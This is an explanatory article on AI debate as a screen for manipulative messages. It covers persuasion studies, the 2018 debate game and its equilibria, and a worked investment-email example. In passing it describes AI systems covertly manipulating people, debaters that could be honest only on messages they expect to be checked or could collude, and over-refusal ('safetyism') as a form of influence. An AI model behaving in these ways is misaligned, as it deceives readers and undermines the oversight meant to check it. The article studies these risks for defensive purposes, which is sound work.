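# AI debate for screening manipulative messages, and the game-theoretic case that debaters tell the truth

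## Why some messages may be unsafe to read, and what AI debate is

Screening by AI debate is a proposed defence against manipulative writing. Before someone reads a message, such as an email, a report or the output of another AI, two AI systems read it and argue over whether that person can safely see it. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which system won, normally without having read the message. The proposal draws on research into how far AI can change people's minds, and on a 2018 method for supervising AI systems by making them argue with each other.

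A person would ordinarily have to read a message to find out whether it is manipulative, and by then it may already have manipulated them. Their own judgment afterwards is poor evidence, because people who have been misled by a text may well feel that it gave them good reasons. Asking a colleague to read it instead puts the colleague at the same risk. A single AI system could screen the message without exposing anyone to it, but the person couldn't check the result without reading the message. A second AI system with an incentive to point out the first one's mistakes might provide that check.

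### Manipulation and persuasion

Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication, whether or not they would endorse the change on reflection. Manipulation is influence that leads someone to a belief or action they would reject on informed reflection. Suppose two letters urge a retired teacher to move her savings to a new fund. The first lists the charges of both funds, which she can check. The second falsely warns that her bank is about to collapse and adds that the offer closes tonight. Either letter might persuade her. Once she knew all the facts, she would stand by a decision based on the charges but want to undo one based on the false warning, so the second letter is manipulative.

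Writers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, partly because they define "persuasion" differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some use the word broadly, to include manipulation, while others reserve it for appeals to reason. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon uses the narrower sense, in which persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them.

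There is also a dispute over whether manipulation lies in the method or the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines it by method, as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. On this account, manipulation always wrongs the target, even if nothing bad follows. The paper contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits such techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The test of informed reflection is closer to the second view and can give a different answer from DeepMind's definition. A false deadline that hurries someone into a purchase they would have made anyway is manipulation by DeepMind's definition but passes the test. A letter containing only true statements can fail the test because it leaves out one awkward fact.

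Many accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery, which requires someone who intends to trick. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that these accounts fit generative AI badly, because a person may unwittingly use it to produce manipulative text, and manipulation may emerge from its automated behaviour without anyone intending it. The boundary is also unclear for tactics that people use on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, gaslighting and emotional blackmail, but allows that not everyone will count every item as manipulation. Two honest debaters in a screening debate could therefore agree about every sentence in a message and still disagree about whether to call it manipulative.

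A screener also can't rely on counting suspicious tactics. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal. In another, they gave it only the goal. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

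### How persuasive AI is now

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans publicly beforehand. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI system discussing a neutral topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

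In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversations did. That was about 6 points more than the elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised, and stood to win £1,000. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The debaters still moved people about 4 points less than the AI did. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. This cut its average message from 294 words, sent in under a second, to 55 words, sent after about a minute and a half.

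The slowdown also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across conditions, the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), but accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were also barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05). This matters more for screening than the size of AI's lead over debaters, because it suggests that readers are bad at filtering out false claims themselves.

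In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' effect of about 7 pence. But when the researchers followed up in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could detect no effect on a new donation decision.

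*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by over 10 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. A screener that checked only a message's effect on beliefs could therefore miss its effect on behaviour. Truth also has no reliable advantage when only one side speaks. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, which is mildly encouraging for any scheme that relies on rebuttal, though in a debate the rebuttal may itself be false.

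### The dispute over what the experiments mean

In the autumn of 2026 several writers asked why so little AI persuasion is visible in the world if AI persuades so well. Simon argues that getting people to listen is harder than changing their minds once they have agreed to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for traces of it in the American midterm elections and found few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it Republican, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats in key races. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7 per cent of them. The low reply rate supports Simon's explanation. The polling argument is weaker, because many things affect an election and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades in conversation.

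A field experiment gives the sceptics stronger evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Part of the gap arose because 40 per cent of the first group never saw a mention of basic income. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the arguments, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained exchange. The researchers had also told the chatbot to be restrained, so a more determined manipulator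 might have a larger effect, at a higher risk of discovery.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI's persuasive ability, broadly understood, somewhere between a median person's and a median professional's. Linch notes that donors in the fundraising experiment gave only fractions of a pound, but also cites a case that suggests greater persuasive ability. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor.

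The attention problem is less reassuring for someone who has to read a message than for an electorate. An official who must act on an AI-written report will read it, whatever else competes for their time. Still, nearly all of this research measures conversations, in which the persuader can respond to the other person, and none of it shows that any single text is irresistible. Simon cites a large earlier study in which conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single static messages, so results from dialogue probably overstate what one text can do. An average shift of 14 points on a 100-point scale, most of it gone within a year, is also far from control over somebody's mind. The case for screening rests on what more capable systems might write, and on readers for whom one bad decision would have serious consequences.

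### The 2018 debate game

Debate was first proposed to address a more general worry that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Researchers now call methods for doing this scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the agents could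 then collude on a consistent set of lies.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and gives up. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration, and each picks the reply most damaging to the other. An agent that abandons its answer for a new one, such as Hawaii, loses. A short debate can therefore stand in for a body of argument too large for the judge to read. In an idealised mathematical version, debate lets a judge settle questions far harder than the judge could check alone. OpenAI's 2018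 blog post of the same title compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their evidence was a toy experiment in which the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit beforehand to one false digit, the honest agent won 88.9 per cent of the time. The judge in a screening debate also doesn't see the thing in dispute, but the debaters can make false statements about the message, whereas the agents in the experiment could only reveal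 real pixels.

Irving and colleagues describe something close to screening when they discuss answers too long to show the judge. They suggest that if Bob's answer would do harm, Alice could warn about it while most of it stays hidden. They add that whatever the agents do reveal must be genuine, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown. They saw debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could then answer questions without debating. Screening would require the agents to debate each message during deployment, which the digit experiment does not test.

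### Three kinds of equilibrium

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the central claim holds, both agents would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They also noticed that speaking first might help or hurt an agent, and suggested remedies such as simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed. Because order matters, game theorists have a separate concept for it, which a small zero-sum game can illustrate.

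The first speaker opens the debate by claiming that a message is safe or unsafe, which may be true or false. The second speaker accepts or challenges the claim. The table shows the first speaker's points, and the second speaker gets the negative of that number.

| | Second speaker accepts | Second speaker challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | 0 | +1 |
| **False claim** | +1 | −1 |

So a challenger loses a point for a baseless challenge, and a liar gains a point if the lie isn't exposed but loses one if the second speaker exposes it.

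Suppose both speakers choose at the same moment, so the second has to decide whether to challenge without knowing whether the claim is true. If the first speaker always told the truth, the second would always accept, and the first would then do better by lying. If the first always lied, the second would always challenge, and the first would then do better by telling the truth. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first speaker lies at random one time in three, and the second challenges at random one time in three. At that rate of challenge, the first speaker scores ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ of a point on average by telling the truth, and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ by lying. The second speaker loses ⅓ of a point on average whether it accepts or challenges, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

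In another version of the game, the points are the same but the players move in turn, and the second speaker hears the claim and can tell whether it is true. The second speaker does best by accepting a true claim, which leaves the first speaker with 0, and challenging a lie, which leaves the first speaker with −1. A first speaker who foresees this tells the truth. This result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first, expecting the other's best reply.

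A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Truth-telling is still not dominant here, because lying would score higher against a careless second speaker who accepted everything. If an unchallenged lie scored 0 instead of +1, truth-telling would become dominant, because it would do as well as lying when the second speaker accepts and better when the second speaker challenges. Dominance is the most demanding of the three conditions, and the most reassuring because it does not depend on a competent opponent.

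All of this depends on the −1 in the table, which represents a judge siding with the challenger when the claim is a lie. That judges will do this is, in simplified form, the central claim of Irving and colleagues. If the judge sided with the liar instead, the −1 would be +1, and lying would be the dominant strategy.

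## How a screening debate would run, step by step

Besides a claim and a challenge, a working screen needs software to hold the message back, a standard for the debaters to argue about, and someone to decide what happens to the message afterwards. No established procedure exists yet, but one invented email is enough to show how a simple version would work.

Ruth has just sold her dental practice. Larkfield Orchards emails her to offer a share in its apple farms. The company and the farms are real, and its claim that investors have earned 8 per cent a year for three years is true. The offer closes on Friday. The email also says she can ask for her money back at any time. That is true, but clause 14 of the attached terms lets the company refuse for the first five years.

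### From arrival to delivery

Ruth's email software holds the message back before she sees any of it, including the subject line, where a manipulative sender could put the most important words. Both debaters receive the email, its attachments and the definition of manipulation they will apply. The software keeps the original to check quotations.

The debaters also need to know something about Ruth. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of AI assistants that exploit customers' vulnerabilities, tested how much depends on the person addressed by keeping an assistant's reply fixed and changing only the sentence in which the customer had disclosed something personal. Of 4,810 pairs of message and reply, 4,226 involved replies whose label changed with that sentence. A classifier that saw both texts was right 91.7 per cent of the time, while one that saw only the reply did no better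 than chance. The judges found only 14.3 per cent of the altered pairs natural, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversation. Still, a Friday deadline that a professional investor would ignore might rush Ruth, who has never bought shares. The debaters can't assess that without a description of her, which would be just as useful to a manipulator who obtained it.

The first speaker opens by claiming that the email is safe or that it is manipulative, and gives one reason. Suppose it says the email is safe because the company, the farms and the returns are all genuine. The second speaker can concede, which ends the debate, or challenge. Here it challenges, quoting the sentence about getting money back and then clause 14. The first speaker replies that Ruth could find the clause herself. The second answers that the clause is on page 31 and that she has only until Friday. The argument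 has now narrowed to whether Ruth would still be content to have invested based on this email once she knew about clause 14.

The judge, who has not read the email and sees only what the rules of the debate allow, decides for the second speaker. The judge might be another AI model, a trained employee or Ruth herself, though using Ruth is riskier. If the first speaker had opened with "manipulative" and cited clause 14, the second speaker's best move would have been to concede, and the judge would not have needed to decide.

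Concessions keep the procedure practical, because most messages are harmless and a debater that never conceded would force a full debate over each of them. But if only the final verdict counts, a losing debater has no reason to concede. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a scoring rule in which the winner of each exchange gains one point, the loser loses two, and the points add up. Under this rule, a debater that has made a bad argument does better to concede than to defend it with another bad argument and lose two more points. However, the game is no longer zero-sum, so the debaters might gain by colluding.

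Once the judge has decided, the software can deliver the message unchanged, deliver it with a warning, replace it with a summary, or withhold it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes a similar scale for "guardian angel" software, which would watch for decisions its user might regret. That software could do nothing, show subtle visual cues, ask gentle questions, give explicit warnings or, if the user has agreed, alert someone they trust.

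A warning suits Ruth's email because the danger lies in one missing fact. If a line at the top states that the company can refuse withdrawals for five years, she can read the rest at little risk. Warnings probably help less against a message that works through fear or affection. Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* defines "highly competent persuasion" as an AI system having an even chance of getting someone to trust it more than other sources, despite that person knowing that it may be lying and talking to it for as long as they like. Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, though she described her figures as "very made-up".

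A mistaken warning can itself do harm. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents debate whether claims were misinformation, then showed people the transcripts. When the system reached the right answer, its transcripts were about as persuasive as corrections by human experts, but when it was wrong, they could reinforce people's misconceptions, even alongside an expert's accurate explanation. It is therefore safer to attach a short fact that Ruth can check, such as the clause number, than the whole debate. A transcript might also repeat the passages the screen was meant to keep from her.

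A summary would give Ruth the offer, the past returns, the deadline and the five-year restriction without the company's wording. That would remove much of the emotional pressure, but she would be reading another AI-written text, which could mislead her just as easily. The debaters could argue over the summary too, and because it is short, a judge could read all of it. If the software withholds the email altogether, it should at least tell Ruth who wrote to her and roughly why she can't see the message.

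### Where the proposal comes from

Barnes, whose essay draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests several defences against persuasive AI, including limiting the time people spend with it, banning or labelling manipulative systems, and teaching critical thinking. She also suggests that developers build filters that can tell manipulative content from usefully informative content, and that individuals use them to choose what to read. The idea leaves open how a filter would tell the two apart, and why its user should believe it.

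Debate is a possible answer to both questions. Tom Davidson, in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), suggests rewarding one AI for persuading a human that another AI is being manipulative. The accuser could support its case by cross-examining the other AI. If that AI gives an innocent reason for something it did, the accuser makes a copy of it, changes the task so that the reason no longer applies, and sees whether the copy still does the same thing. This test would work for screening only when the message comes from an AI system that the debaters can copy and rerun, so they couldn't use it on a message from Larkfield's sales department.

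Debate was background to Davidson's main proposal, which was to train one AI in a secure setting to manipulate people, have a second AI identify its techniques, and teach simpler "detector" AIs to recognise them. The detectors could help people judge debates. They could also monitor chatbots, where a full debate would be impractical, while people checked random samples of the detectors' work. Davidson doubted that the approach would scale to superintelligent AI, and noted that it would miss some tactics, such as never saying anything good about a group the speaker wants to undermine.

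In Davidson's version, the AI under suspicion takes part in the debate. A screening debate happens before anyone reads the message, and the sender, who may be human, has no part in it. The 2018 idea of debating a mostly hidden answer is closer to screening, but those agents would debate answers they had produced themselves, rather than a stranger's email. Nobody seems to have published a full design for screening messages by debate, or a trial of one.

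The closest experiment used phishing emails, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. In *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection*, Nguyen, Childress and Yin (2025) had one AI model argue that an email was phishing and another argue that it was legitimate. After two rounds, a third model received the four arguments and gave a verdict. The researchers tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, on 12,798 emails from five public collections. Every combination of models was at least 98 per cent accurate on every collection, and mixing the two models worked slightly better than using only one.

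That is weak evidence for a screening debate. Nguyen and colleagues report no results for a single model working alone, so their figures can't show that debating helped. They assigned the sides, so neither debater could choose its claim or concede, and they did not train the debaters through the game. Ruth's email would also be a harder case than most phishing, because the sender is who it claims to be and every sentence is true. *PhishDebate* (2025) extends the method to fraudulent websites and mentions similar work on spam, but these screeners also look for fraud or junk mail rather than influence that a reader would reject on reflection.

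### Using the verdict to decide, and using it to train

The verdict on Ruth's email determines what happens to it and can also supply the reward that trains the debaters. In training, they argue over many messages, and a learning algorithm makes the kinds of arguments that won more likely in future.

The judge faces different demands when screening messages than when training the debaters. During screening, it may have only seconds to decide, and a wrong verdict harms one reader. During training, it can take all day because no reader is waiting. Occasional random mistakes matter less in training, because they partly cancel out over many debates, but consistent mistakes matter more. If the judge always trusts a confident tone, both debaters will learn to sound confident, and that habit will affect every message they screen.

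During training, somebody can also check the judge's decisions. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a debate project in which a human judge chooses between two answers and then learns whether the choice was right, so the judge is trained too. For screening, the messages could include investment appeals that courts later found to be fraudulent. But a judge who trained only on discovered frauds would get little practice with subtler manipulation, whose victims may never have noticed it.

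If training works, most of the debates may become unnecessary. The first speaker would have learned to make claims that survive a challenge, so its opening claim could serve as the screen, and the operator would run full debates only on a sample of messages. In Ruth's case, one AI would read her email, call it manipulative and cite clause 14, and the software would act on that. This would take much less computation, but Ruth would again have to trust a single AI, with the sampled debates as the only check on it. The first speaker must not be able to tell which messages will go to debate, or it could be honest only about those.

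A random sample is a poor check when manipulation is rare. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is manipulative and the first speaker catches 95 per cent of these. Among 100,000 messages, 100 will be manipulative and the first speaker will miss five. If the operator runs debates on a random 1 per cent of messages, it will sample a missed one only about once in every two million messages screened. The operator would learn far more by planting manipulative messages. With 200 of these, a 95 per cent catch rate would mean about ten misses, and a sudden fall in the rate would be obvious. The operator could also run a debate whenever the first speaker calls a message manipulative. That would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't catch manipulative messages that the first speaker called safe.

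### When to withhold a message

Even a good screen makes mistakes, so a verdict of "manipulative" doesn't settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the message is manipulative, given everything known about it, including the verdict. *Harm* is what the reader would lose on average by reading a manipulative message, and *benefit* is what she would gain on average by reading a harmless one. If the only choices are to deliver the message or withhold it, the software should withhold it if

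p × harm > (1 − p) × benefit.

The left side is the expected loss from delivering the message and the right side is the expected loss from withholding it. The rule is equivalent to withholding the message whenever *p* is greater than benefit ÷ (benefit + harm). If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent.

Suppose a manipulative investment appeal has a one in 20 chance of costing Ruth £40,000, an average harm of £2,000. Honest appeals are worth £20 each to her, since she would ignore most of them. Suppose also that 100 out of 100,000 messages are manipulative, and that the screen catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 manipulative messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so 95 of the 2,093 flagged messages, or about 4.5 per cent, are manipulative.

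So the screen is wrong about more than 95 per cent of the messages it flags, but withholding them is still better than delivering them. Delivering a flagged appeal would cost Ruth about £91 on average (0.045 × £2,000), and withholding it about £19 (0.955 × £20). A warning might be better than either. If it prevented 90 per cent of the harm and lost 10 per cent of the benefit, the average cost would be about £11. But if it prevented less than about 81 per cent of the harm, withholding would be better.

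With the same figures, Ruth should read even the flagged messages if the harm is less than about 21 times the benefit. Above that, she should read only the messages the screen has cleared. She can keep reading those until the harm is almost 20,000 times the benefit, because only about one in 20,000 of them is manipulative. Without a screen, she would have to stop reading altogether once the harm exceeded 999 times the benefit.

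The 95 and 2 per cent are invented, and measured rates have been worse. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether AI judges could spot ten kinds of covert influence in chatbot replies, including false authority, hidden advertising and emotional pressure. Half of the replies contained covert influence. In the test most like screening, the judge had to classify a reply as manipulative or not without being told what kind of manipulation to look for. The table combines the judges' error rates with the assumption that one message in 1,000 is manipulative.

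| Screener | Manipulative messages caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged message is manipulative | Withhold if harm ÷ benefit is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 21 |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.6% | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 0.7% | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 0.15% | 673 |

For Ruth, with a ratio of 100, a flag from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4 would not be enough reason to withhold an email. A flag from o3 would be enough, but o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies. When Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 definitions of all ten kinds of influence, its misses fell from 27 per cent to 18, but its false alarms rose from 10 per cent to 21. The manipulation in the test was also meant to be obvious, so subtler messages would probably be harder to catch.

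Newer models may do better than these three. More importantly, each judge worked alone. A debate might well reduce false alarms, because a second speaker with an incentive to refute a baseless accusation could point out the innocent explanation. This is one of the main reasons to prefer debate to a single screener, but no one has measured the effect in screening manipulative messages.

The base rate matters as much as the error rates. If one message in 20 were manipulative, as might be true for an official targeted by a foreign government, a flag from the invented screen would be right about 71 per cent of the time. The phishing experiment's 98 or 99 per cent accuracy came from a collection in which about half of the emails were phishing, and it means less in an ordinary inbox. If such a system misclassified 1 per cent of both phishing and legitimate emails, and one email in 1,000 were phishing,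 only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### Over-blocking and control of the filter

The invented screen withholds about 21 harmless messages for every manipulative one it stops. Under the decision rule, this is acceptable when the harm is large enough, but the rule gives every harmless message the same value. Some are worth more than others, and those may be more likely to set off an alarm. Srivastav and colleagues found that simple classifiers often flagged harmless text because it shared vocabulary or style with manipulative text. An urgent email from a pharmacist about contaminated tablets resembles a scam, and Ruth could lose far more than £20 by missing it. The software would therefore need to estimate the benefit of each kind of message separately.

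Over-blocking is also hard to notice. Ruth may never find out that the screen withheld a good offer or a letter from an old friend, whereas she will discover a fraud it let through when her money disappears. Complaints will therefore push the operator towards blocking more, even when it already blocks too much. A log showing each withheld message's sender, its subject in neutral words and the reason for withholding it would let Ruth notice some mistakes. She could also ask the software to release a few harmless-looking withheld messages at random, although this would expose her to some risk.

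Too much caution can be a form of influence. Srivastav and colleagues include "safetyism" among their ten kinds of influence. A system does this when it refuses legitimate requests as unsafe and so shapes what its users think is acceptable to discuss. A screen that withheld every argument for an unpopular policy would do the same to its readers, even if it wrote nothing itself.

Whoever sets the values of harm and benefit decides what the reader sees. If customers blame an email provider for fraud but not for blocked mail they never knew about, the provider has a reason to set the harm too high. A government could count criticism of itself as harm. Barnes imagines a pessimistic future in which people "need to use protective filter systems to stay sane" and groups with different ideologies become almost completely isolated from each other. These groups welcome technology that locks in their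 existing beliefs because they fear disinformation. She also imagines companies attaching automatic notes to disputed posts and adjusting them based on how well they change readers' minds, which turns a correction into another kind of persuasion. A provider that tested which warnings Ruth was most likely to obey would be doing much the same thing.

Forethought makes a related distinction between tools that help people act as they would wish to and similar tools that constrain or manipulate them. It says people may find guardian angels paternalistic and probably won't tolerate them until they are very reliable. Letting Ruth choose the operator, set the thresholds and overrule the verdict would answer part of the objection, but a manipulator could then phone her and talk her into releasing the email. A compromise would be to let her overrule the screen only after a day's delay, or once she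 had spoken to someone she trusts. Larkfield's Friday deadline would then be a reason for her to be suspicious, though an honest company might have a deadline too.

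## Whether a defending AI can recognise what an attacker can write

The debate over Ruth's email worked because one debater noticed clause 14. If neither had seen anything wrong, the first would have honestly called the email safe, the second would have conceded, and Ruth would have read it. Rewarding honesty can't prevent that failure, because neither debater would have been lying, so screening also needs an AI that can recognise the manipulation another AI can write.

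Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, thinks an AI could usually recognise manipulation written by an equally capable AI. He argued this in a 2021 online exchange with Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy. Christiano had published a story about AI going wrong, and Dai asked why the people in it weren't driven mad by AI propaganda. Christiano answered that most of them would never see any. Automated systems would look at their messages first and tell them what effect each was meant to have. The two were discussing filters in general, but debaters screening messages would also need to be able to recognise manipulation.

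### The argument from equal capability

Christiano argues that an attacker sends a message because it predicts that the reader will probably respond as the attacker wants, for a reason the reader wouldn't endorse. A defender with the same abilities can make the same prediction from the message, which gives it grounds to block the message, add a caveat or report the sender. Christiano concludes that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one.

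His clearest case is an attacker that generates many messages, estimates the effect of each and sends the one it expects to be most effective. The defender has less to do, since it only has to assess the message that arrives.

The weak point is the phrase about reasons the reader wouldn't endorse. A high chance that Ruth will invest after reading an email isn't alarming in itself, because a good offer would have the same effect. The attacker only has to predict how she will react, while the defender also has to predict whether she would endorse that reaction on reflection.

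Predicting people's reactions is also much easier to practise than recognising manipulation. Dai had pointed out before the exchange that an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now believes or does what the attacker wanted, while nobody has a comparable test for telling manipulation from useful discussion. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour to talk to an AI and then report their opinions. A defender could use the same data to learn what changes people's minds, but not which of those changes they would regret.

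Readers' ratings would be poor training data for a defending AI. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. A defender trained on such ratings would learn to rate such advisers as helpful too. It might therefore be weaker in this contest than an attacker of equal general ability, unless its developers found better training data, such as people's opinions after they had learned what the adviser was trying to do.

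### What the reader would think, and what she does think

In Christiano's simple model of the contest, X is the judgment a reader would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ is the one she actually reaches. Her AI can't observe X, so it uses X′ to form its best estimate of X, called X″. An attacker sends her a message, M, to distort X′ and so push X″ in the direction it wants.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to invest in Larkfield, and her AI initially puts the chance that ideal deliberation would favour investing at 30 per cent. The table uses invented figures to show how well her actual decision matches the ideal one, with and without a manipulative email, and what the AI should conclude from her decision.

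| | Chance she invests if she ideally would | Chance she invests if she ideally wouldn't | AI's estimate if she decides to invest | AI's estimate if she decides not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the email** | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| **With the email** | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

The email predictably raises the chance that Ruth decides to invest from 38 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) to 91.5 per cent. But an AI that knows the second row barely changes its estimate when she says she wants to invest, because she would probably have said so anyway. In each row, the average of its estimates over her two possible decisions is 30 per cent, the same as its starting estimate.

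Christiano states the general result without a proof. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in any direction that it can predict. The proof is short. Write K for what they both know, and E for an average over the possibilities. Then

E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M] = E[X | K].

The first step holds because a best estimate can't be expected to rise or fall. If the AI expected its estimate of X to be higher tomorrow, it should raise that estimate today. The second step holds because the attacker chose M using only K, so the AI learns nothing new about X when M arrives. X″ may still move once Ruth decides, but the attacker, who also knows only K, can't predict which way.

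Christiano adds that if M shifts X′ predictably, the AI knows that M has made X′ less informative. In the example, Ruth's decision to invest would have raised the AI's estimate from 30 to 63 per cent without the email, but after the email it raises the estimate only to 31. The attacker can't steer the AI, but it can deprive the AI of Ruth's judgment as evidence.

The first result protects an AI that decides on the reader's behalf, but not Ruth if she reads the email and decides for herself, because she will then invest 91.5 per cent of the time regardless of her AI's conclusion. The point about lost information is more useful for screening. If her AI can fill in the second row before she reads the email, that row shows that reading it would make her judgment nearly worthless, which is a reason to hold the email back. A debate about the email would in effect be about what that row contains.

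All this takes X for granted, and Christiano conceded that nobody has a definition of the real ideal process. One approach is to imagine a version of the reader who can choose whatever experiences she thinks would improve her views. Vladimir Slepnev has objected that this imagined reader might conclude she was living in a simulation and change her behaviour. Dai has objected that she might look after her own interests instead of the real reader's.

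Christiano also thinks deliberation is better understood as something people do together, which makes it harder to separate from manipulation. In *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition* (2021), he observes that people need to talk to one another to reach good conclusions, but that the same conversations give each of them a motive to mislead the others. In a comment on the essay, Dai wrote that almost nobody was working out what counts as manipulation, though a sane civilisation would have many people doing so.

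The missing definition of ideal deliberation hardly matters for Larkfield's email, because any sensible version would include reading clause 14. It matters far more when the message is about what the reader ought to value.

### Dai's objections

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI assistant to talk to him in the attacker's name, for years if necessary. The assistant tries to convert him to a religion, ideology or moral theory that he will then spread to his friends, while giving his filters as little as possible to flag. Dai asked how a filter would tell this from a friend who likes discussing ethics, and wanted an example of a sentence the filter might say to him.

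Christiano answered that it depends on the attack. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, the filter should explain the error. If it contains a threat, the filter should help him follow his preferred policy for dealing with threats.

The attack Dai had in mind would look like a normal philosophical conversation. It might well include a false claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false. Suppose Ruth is wondering how much of the money from her dental practice to give away, and an old friend writes to argue that she owes as much to people not yet born as to her own children. A defending AI has no document to quote that would settle the question. Philosophers have long argued about such claims without resolving them, and an AI could search for the most persuasive case for either side.

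Dai thinks the only full solution would be to understand which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth, a problem known as metaphilosophy. Dai's earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why this is a problem for debate in particular. A proof can end an argument in mathematics, but a philosophical argument may have no fixed number of rounds after which the right side is sure to be ahead, because somebody can always raise a new consideration. A screening debate has to stop at some point, and the side that is ahead then might have lost if the debate had gone on for another round.

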